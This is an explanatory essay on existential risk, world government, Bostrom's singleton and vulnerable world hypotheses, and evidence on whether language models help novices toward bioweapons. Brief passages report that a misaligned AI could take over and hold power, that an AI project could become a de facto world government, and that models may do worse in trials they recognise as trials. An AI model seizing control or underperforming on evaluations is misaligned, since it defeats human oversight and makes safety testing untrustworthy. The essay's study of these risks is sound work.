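# Global Governance, Existential Risk and the Idea of a Dominant AI as World Government

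## What existential risk, global governance and a singleton mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global governance is the body of rules, institutions and practices through which people manage problems that cross borders. A world government is a single political authority able to make and enforce rules over all states and people. Writers on existential risk connect these ideas in two ways. Some argue that national governments cannot contain dangers such as engineered pandemics, and that the world needs an authority above them. Others argue that an artificial intelligence, or whoever controlled it, could gain a large enough lead over everyone else to become a world government in effect, even if no one had set out to create one. Both debates use the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making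 agency at the top.

### Existential risk and lesser catastrophes

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local population or all of humanity. Its intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if they die or suffer damage that radically reduces the life they could have had. Having a car stolen is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which means a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

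This definition excludes even very large disasters. The Black Death, the influenza epidemics and both world wars do not qualify, because none of them determined the long-term fate of the species. Bostrom also excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, but he counts an all-out exchange between the largest nuclear powers as an existential risk, since nobody can be sure that the survivors would rebuild. A pandemic could therefore kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, though an engineered virus that combined long latency with high virulence and mortality might cause one.

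An outcome can count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang", but he also describes "crunches", in which human life goes on but its further development stops forever. Much depends on whether the harm is permanent. He classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover afterwards, while the same regime without end would meet his definition. This is why some writers list a bad world government among the existential risks. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early.

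The label also implies little about likelihood. Bostrom uses the best estimate available at the time, so he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people then feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. Anyone who uses an existential risk to justify new political institutions still has to show how probable the disaster is and how much the institutions would reduce that probability.

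### From national rules to a world state

Governments can respond to such risks in ways that differ in who makes the rules and who can enforce them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | One state makes and enforces rules on its own territory | The United States requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the federal government |
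| Treaty | States promise one another to follow a rule, and each carries it out at home | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
| International agency with inspection powers | States let an outside body check what they do | The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material to weapons |
| Federation with its own enforcement | Member states keep their governments, but a common authority makes law in some fields and can compel them to obey | The United World Federalists' plan, from the late 1940s, to turn the United Nations into a universal federation |
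| Unitary world state | One government holds supreme authority everywhere | Dante's universal monarch, from the early fourteenth century |

The first three arrangements exist, but on a world scale the last two have only been proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the history of these proposals. Dante reasoned that when two equal rulers quarrel, someone with wider jurisdiction has to judge between them, and that the chain of judges must end in one supreme judge. The United World Federalists proposed a less sweeping arrangement, in which states would give up their unrestricted right to amass weapons and wage war, and would submit their disputes to institutions that could enforce a verdict.

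The largest step on the scale is from inspection to federation. Inspectors can discover and report a breach, but the states decide what to do about it. A federation of the kind in the table could act against the offender. The word "federation" is also used for weaker arrangements, though. Kant proposed a "federation of peoples" that would acquire no state-like power over its members, which places it much closer to a treaty.

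Global governance, in its widest familiar sense, covers this entire range. *Our Global Neighborhood*, the 1995 report of the international Commission on Global Governance, defined it as all the ways in which individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs. That includes bodies with power to enforce compliance, as well as informal arrangements, citizens' movements and multinational companies. The commissioners added that they were not calling for world government or world federalism. Some scholars use the term more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne-Marie Slaughter uses it to mean a looser form of collective regulation "without coercion", which would exclude the bottom of the table.

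World government occupies only that bottom end. The same entry quotes the international lawyer Richard Falk's list of its minimum features: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some centralized leadership. A strong federation or a unitary state could meet these conditions, but no treaty or inspectorate comes close. Arguing that existential risks demand stronger global governance is therefore not enough to justify a world government, and several disputes in this field are about how far a given argument goes toward justifying one.

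### Bostrom's singleton

The concept of a singleton is independent of this scale because it concerns who is in control, whatever the kind of institution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) takes the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations, which depends on dues that its members can withhold, has neither power.

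Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have an obvious ruler. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

Other examples of a singleton have no ruler in the ordinary sense. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people follow it and can recognise other followers, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, so the code might spread to everyone. If it prescribed enough to coordinate world society towards common goals, it would be a singleton even without a parliament or army. Bostrom also counts as a singleton a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures have come to share the same basic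 values.

These cases can all solve global coordination problems, in which all parties would gain if everyone held back but each would be worse off holding back alone. An arms race is the standard example. Bostrom also gives the example of a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone could have shared.

The definition implies very little else. A singleton could contain many different independent people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by voting. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might only guarantee security and be almost undetectable in daily life. A singleton could also be a tyranny, and Bostrom warns that if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it.

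He concludes that world government is only one of many types of singleton. But a world government might not be a singleton. By his own account, a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. A weak world federation that a strong member could defy or break up would seemingly not be one either, since it could not protect its own supremacy. Kant thought such weakness likely because, he wrote, laws lose their force as a government extends its range.

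### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He gives very different kinds of reasons for it, but no model or numerical estimate.

One reason to expect a singleton is the historical trend toward larger scales of political organization. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and the last century added regional alliances and international organizations. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. This is suggestive at best, because the colonial empires also broke up in the last century, which the Commission on Global Governance says nearly quadrupled the number of sovereign states. Bostrom could reply that the new states joined the United Nations and so added to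 the top layer of organization. But that layer lacks the powers of a singleton, and the trend doesn't show that it will acquire them.

Another reason is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could all make central control easier. A single agency might also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and use that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom concedes that some technologies, such as cryptography, can instead help people escape central control.

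Support for a singleton could also grow after a disaster. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both created in response to world wars, and a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might lead people to go further. He allows that "enlightened resistance" could prevent a singleton if its costs and risks exceeded its benefits.

Finally, a singleton might be perpetually stable once it had formed, if it could detect and stop every internal challenge. Bostrom does not spell out how much this would matter to the hypothesis, but with permanence, even a small chance of a singleton forming in each century could eventually add up to a large one. Suppose that the chance is 1 per cent in any century, and that a singleton never falls. After a hundred centuries, the chance that one exists is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that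 humanity survives and that the chance never drops to zero.

The singleton hypothesis is weaker than it may sound, because it has no deadline and a shared moral code would make it true. Someone could accept it and still think that a world government or a dominant AI is unlikely in this century, or ever.

### Terms from the debate on AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions of the threshold differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with tests designed for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*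 (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals intended by its designers or its principals, meaning whoever it is supposed to serve. An aligned system is not necessarily good for everyone, because its principals may have bad goals. Misalignment makes a loss of control more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

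An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) have in mind years of advances compressed into months or less. AI systems act as extra researchers, their research yields better systems, and those systems enlarge the research workforce. They see preliminary and mixed evidence that this loop could overcome its obstacles, which include a shortage of computing power for experiments.

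A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to permit complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. For example, a state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to destroy its rivals without being able to rule them.

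### The two claims and where people part

The argument from existential risk is that separate national governments cannot control some dangers, so civilization needs an authority above them. Its best-known support is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought that its author describes as work in progress, makes a recent version of the claim about AI. It argues that if alignment is achievable and the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a "de facto world government", meaning a body that has the effective powers of a world government although nobody established it as one. The note also lists other outcomes, in which competitors soon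 catch up, governments coordinate, or a misaligned AI takes over and holds the power itself. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers both a ruling project and a ruling AI, provided it could keep its supremacy.

The claim that the world needs a world authority and the claim that an AI project may become one do not imply each other. A person could accept the first while doubting the second. Neither claim settles whether such an authority would be legitimate, that is, whether it would have the right to rule as well as the power.

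People who disagree about whether the world needs a global authority mainly disagree about whether agreements between states can do enough. Falk, for example, thought humane governance without a world government was both more likely and more desirable. People also dispute whether one AI system or project could get far enough ahead to dominate, since rivals might catch up, threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make advanced chips. Another dispute is over how long a bad world regime would last, which determines whether it would be an endurable disaster or an existential one. People also disagree about whether several governments could share control of a dominant AI without one of them seizing it.

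## The case that existential risks need authority above national governments

Bostrom gives the fullest version of this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck, since it has never been especially careful about what it draws.

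His main example changes one fact of nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but in his example anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Most people would never want to destroy a city, but a few would, out of hatred or delusion or to extort money, and the threat of punishment would not stop those ready to die.

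### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a conditional claim. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world is in that condition if it has these features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States lack the surveillance and interception they would need to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
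- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, such a death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

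This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom set it there because he was asking when the consequences of the present world order would be bad enough to justify drastic political change, and people might accept considerable surveillance or a loss of sovereignty to prevent something less than extinction. He defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Proof that some technology was extremely likely to kill two billion people would support the ordinary version, but it would not show that humanity could never recover.

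### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what makes the technology dangerous, and the sorting matters because the remedies differ.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example | Does preventive policing help? | Does global governance help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it | A physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | Not in general | Only if it makes people more cautious |
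| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Yes, it is the main remedy | Yes, if some states will not police their own people |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use devastating force | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Little, and it may make things worse | Yes, it is the main remedy |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times more severe than the real one | Usually not needed | Yes, to stop states from free-riding |

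Type 0 covers honest mistakes. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. A similar mistake in the earlier calculations about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere might have ended human life in 1945, and a world authority could have made that mistake too.

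In a type 2a case, the danger comes from conflict between states. During the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike first. Perfect control within a state's own borders would not remove that incentive. Bostrom adds that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. A global institution could order all states to dismantle the weapons and could inspect them for compliance, or it could keep its own arsenal to guard against cheating.

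Type 2b involves far more actors, but it is easier to police. Emissions build up slowly, governments can fine polluters afterwards, and a few offenders who escape punishment do little harm. However, a state acting alone cannot make other states adopt the rules.

An engineered pandemic would usually belong to type 1. The more destructive a single use of a technology is, the harder the technology can be to use and still leave the world vulnerable. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

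Such a pathogen calls for both remedies. Police would have to stop the team before the release, because deterrence fails against people who are willing to die and arresting them afterwards would not stop the disease. Police would have to do this in every country, because an epidemic that starts in a state with weak policing spreads to all the others.

### A calculation with many actors

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that one million people can make a pandemic agent, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. If N people each try with probability q, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − q)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, or about 63 per cent a year in this example. The table adds interception and assumes that each year is like the last.

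| Policing | Chance of catastrophe in a year | In ten years | In a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Over 99.9% | Virtually certain |
| 99% of attempts intercepted everywhere | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| All attempts intercepted, except in states that hold 5% of the capable people | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% of attempts intercepted everywhere | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Stopping 99 per cent of murders would be remarkable for a police force, but the same success rate here leaves about as much risk over a century as there was originally in a single year. The 5 per cent of capable people who live in states outside the system add even more risk, about five times what would remain each year if the system covered every state and missed 1 per cent of attempts.

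All of this depends on the assumptions, and the weakest is that every attempt succeeds. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that building a biological weapon requires many difficult steps in sequence, and that seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each leave less than a 1 per cent chance of completing them all. In the example, those odds would cut the annual risk without any policing from 63 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, slightly lower than the 1 per cent that remains when every attempt works and police intercept 99 per cent of them. Over a century, the risk would still add up to 54 per cent. Better tools could undo much of the protection. If they raised the chance of success at every step to 80 per cent, the annual risk would be about 19 per cent, but if they made one step certain and left the other six at 50 per cent, it would be only about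 1.6 per cent.

The calculation also treats attempts as independent. In practice they might cluster, because one attack inspires others or a movement recruits many people at once. If nine years in ten had no attempts and the tenth brought ten on average, the long-run average would still be one attempt a year, but the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year would fall to about 10 per cent.

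The million people in this example are also interchangeable, unlike real people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, suggests first asking why terrorism is so rare. He answers that most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have deep expertise in biology. If people with the skills to make a pathogen tend to have careers and stable lives, q may be far lower among them than among the public. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that AI will break this link by giving expertise to malicious people of average ability. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any penalty. He offers no data for this, and the number of such people who could also make a pathogen matters more than their total number.

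Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, for example by persuading people not to attack, would reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would take one willing attacker or a thousand to cause disaster, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans four orders, halving the residual would prevent disaster in about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases.

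### Why one missing state matters

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. With many public goods, the contributions add up. If one country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by an extra tonne, that makes up for a tonne another country failed to cut. But with a weakest-link public good, the lowest contribution sets the level everyone gets. The standard illustration is a low-lying island where each household maintains the stretch of dike in front of its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and the household with the highest wall floods along with the rest. If state i makes an effort of xᵢ, everyone's protection is the minimum of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

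Pandemic prevention comes close to this. In the example above, the uncovered states add risk only in proportion to the number of capable people who live there, but attackers can travel. Bostrom notes that the United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens but that no global system exists, so bad actors could "shop around" for laxer rules. If everyone who wanted to attack could move to the uncovered states, the annual risk would return to 63 per cent, even with perfect policing elsewhere.

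One argument for policing by an authority above the state is that a country might refuse the necessary surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates, because its choice would expose everyone else to the disease. An effective global institution could compel the country to act.

The weakest-link structure does not show that compulsion is always necessary. A government that neglects its stretch of a shared dike gets flooded too, so it has less to gain from shirking than a government that leaves others to cut emissions. If the weak state is poor, richer states can protect themselves by paying to secure its laboratories. Compulsion matters when a state could act but refuses, perhaps because its leaders think the danger is exaggerated, value something else more, or are running a secret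 weapons programme.

### What near-perfect policing would involve

Bostrom first considers less drastic measures and thinks each has gaps. Censorship would at best buy time, because others can rediscover what one laboratory keeps secret. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already widely available. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he doubts that defences will always catch up with the means of destruction. He turns to surveillance for a general solution to type 1 cases.

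To show how far surveillance might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI systems classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Other people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be used.

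He suggests that monitoring the entire world may soon be affordable, and calculates that it would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 a person each year. This requires GDP per head to be above $14,000. At market exchange rates, it was roughly $11,500 when his paper appeared, so monitoring would have taken about 1.2 per cent of GDP. GDP per head has since risen to around $14,000, which makes the claim borderline. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries (purchasing power parity), GDP per head was about $17,500 in 2019, which puts the cost at about 0.8 per cent, and is now over $20,000, which puts it under 0.7 per cent. Market rates are the better guide for cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity suits the wages of local officers.

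The cost is close to 1 per cent on either measure, so the choice of exchange rate hardly affects the argument. The $140 is more uncertain, because Bostrom supposes this figure and does not estimate what the system would cost. Suppose the system needed one officer on duty at all times for every 1,000 people. Covering 168 hours a week takes just over four full-time workers. At $140 per person, the $140,000 available would pay each worker about $33,000 and leave nothing for equipment. The system is therefore affordable only if AI does almost all of the watching.

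False alarms would cause a different kind of harm. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, the million capable people in the earlier example would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real plot. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. This example would require the public to accept ten times as many, even without counting false alarms among the billions of people who could not make a pathogen at all.

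### The argument from timing

Bostrom doubts that waiting for a specific danger to appear would leave enough time to put either remedy in place. Governments have to be convinced that an agreement is necessary, then negotiate it, then set up bodies to carry it out, and a single holdout can delay them for years. By the time one reluctant state has agreed, another may have changed its mind. A surveillance system would also take many years to build. But a dangerous discovery in biology could go from a journal article to a popular blog within days.

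The Cold War is Bostrom's main evidence. For decades both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the risk and saved a great deal of money, but they had built some 70,000 warheads at the peak and achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks it would be unsafe to count on a greater danger making governments cooperate, because a more dangerous technology could also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

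In a note, Bostrom mentions a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, through which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to negotiate after scientists had found the cause, whereas a pathogen that anyone could make would not leave time for negotiation.

He therefore suggests that states could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever later took power could switch it on. It might be possible to require several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system, but he does not claim to know how likely that is to work.

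### How close such a vulnerability is

The case for acting early is stronger if many people will soon be able to make a pandemic pathogen. Much of the recent evidence is about whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help untrained people do this.

The models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, and novices using LLMs scored 28 per cent, well below the 55 to 61 per cent that the latest models scored alone. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported a best result of 43.8 per cent in April 2025.

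The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with training only in safety and how to use LLMs. Their tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were turned off.

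LLMs did not help people complete the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs finished it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

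This null result comes from a trial too small to settle the matter. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. Real attackers would have to do all of this, so even the few who finished had not shown that they could make a weapon.

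How long the result will hold depends partly on why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that people learn laboratory technique better by watching than by reading. But a later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the LLMs often gave participants wrong advice. Better models can fix the advice, but they may do less to make up for poor manual skill, at least until robots do more of the work.

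Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares this result with the laboratory trial and concludes that the models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. That would greatly affect the size of N, but Hong's trial did not test it.

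Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the help that models give in biology as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and warns that models may do worse in a trial if they recognise it as one. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) claims laboratory evidence that the best models do help non-experts, which would be important if other groups confirmed it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the model's developer, describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The developer concluded that neither gave material help. The trial had a small sample with a significant outlier and involved no laboratory work, so it adds little to what Hong and colleagues found. No randomized laboratory trial of similar size appears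 to have tested models released in 2026.

AI can also expand what experts can do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. Such specialised tools used to require considerable skill, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly do some of the design work themselves, which opens it to more people.

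None of this shows that a million people, or even a thousand, could cause a pandemic today, or that the number will stay small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they evidently think a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things holding attackers back.

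### An argument from international relations

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that the world is likely to get the stronger global institutions it may need. They define a world system of governance as global institutions that greatly reduce war between states, settle disputes with an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. This could be a centralized world state or a voluntary union of sovereign states.

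Writers have drawn on rival theories of international relations to predict authority above national governments. Realists hold that states put survival first because no higher authority protects them. Some realists concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made this arrangement untenable, and James Burnham expected either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly on the bomb. Daniel Deudney prefers a federal system in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use such weapons. Constructivists put more weight on ideas and identity. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals and that only a world state can guarantee this, and he guesses that one will form within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to tie states together until war becomes practically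 impossible, as in the European Union.

Jebari and Adler argue that such a system would lower the risk of extinction in several ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and only a war on that scale would use enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. It would also reduce the rivalry that leads states to develop dangerous technology without proper care. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Governments could more easily share vaccines and information in a pandemic, and could move some of their military spending, which was $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023, to other dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that a world government would not care enough about extinction to make much difference, since the United States already has about a twentieth of the world's people to protect. Jebari and Adler reply that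 the benefit comes from removing the rivalry between states, whatever the rulers care about.

The broad definition makes the prediction easier to believe but weakens the conclusion about risk. A voluntary union might well prevent war among its members, which would deal with many type 2a cases. But it might not be able to make an unwilling member monitor its laboratories, which is what Bostrom wants from global governance in a type 1 case. Burnham's empire and the liberals' union are also incompatible outcomes, so the theories that predict them don't count as independent confirmation of the same prediction.

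John Mearsheimer, a realist, rejects the prediction. He argues that states will not submit to institutions that powerful states use for their own ends, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing nuclear-powered fleets, drones and other ways to project force over long distances. They leave the objection about institutions largely to the liberals who dispute it, although their own prediction depends on the answer.

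*Singleton*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that a single world government would ease most existential risks except tyranny. A commenter replied that rivalries between states could become rivalries between groups within one state, and that civil wars and terrorism already happen under existing governments.

The change may also come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Jebari and Adler expect it to take a few centuries, partly because trade has grown from about 25 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk per century stayed constant over the 200 years Wendt suggests, the chance of catastrophe before the system arrived would be 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 per cent. Such a slow trend also wouldn't help against a discovery that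 left only days to respond.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the strength of the reason it gives for stronger policing and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that it is true, but he gives no figure for that probability.

He also does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. Surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and could make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might stop for good, because no other country would be left to show that something better was possible. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor.

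Bostrom's argument also supports less than a full world government. The global institution would have to prevent the most destructive conflicts and make states police the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave nearly everything else to them. It would not have to be democratic, or even legitimate. Bostrom writes that the hypothesis would be satisfied by a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

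For now, he recommends more modest steps. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could vet their staff more carefully, and funders could consider whether a project's results would make a biological weapon easier to build. He expects these measures to cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

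## The case for reducing existential risk without a global authority

Many of Bostrom's critics think separate governments, companies and private groups could do much more than the modest steps he recommends for now, perhaps enough that the world would never need near-total policing or a strong authority above states. Few deny that technology can be dangerous. They disagree with him mainly about how well people can defend themselves, how much a government would do just to protect its own citizens, and whether one authority would make fewer mistakes than many.

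### Defences that make an attack survivable

Whether a technology is a black ball in Bostrom's urn depends partly on what people have already invented. A virus that would devastate a world without vaccines might be only a nuisance in a world with cheap vaccines, good masks and clean indoor air. Some critics conclude that fast and wide technological progress is the best protection. They argue that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, drawing many balls at once makes it more likely that the technology and its antidote arrive together, and drawing them faster shortens the time the world has the technology without the antidote.

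Both effects exist, but a simple model suggests they are small. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one dangerous technology and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, both come out together in only 9 per cent of cases, so the danger still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. If people draw single balls but attackers need five years to exploit a discovery, the antidote comes too late in about 40 per cent of cases at two new technologies a year, and in 32 per cent at four a year. This gain disappears if faster progress also halves the time attackers need. An attacker may also need only one release, while an antidote protects nobody until people have made it and distributed it widely.

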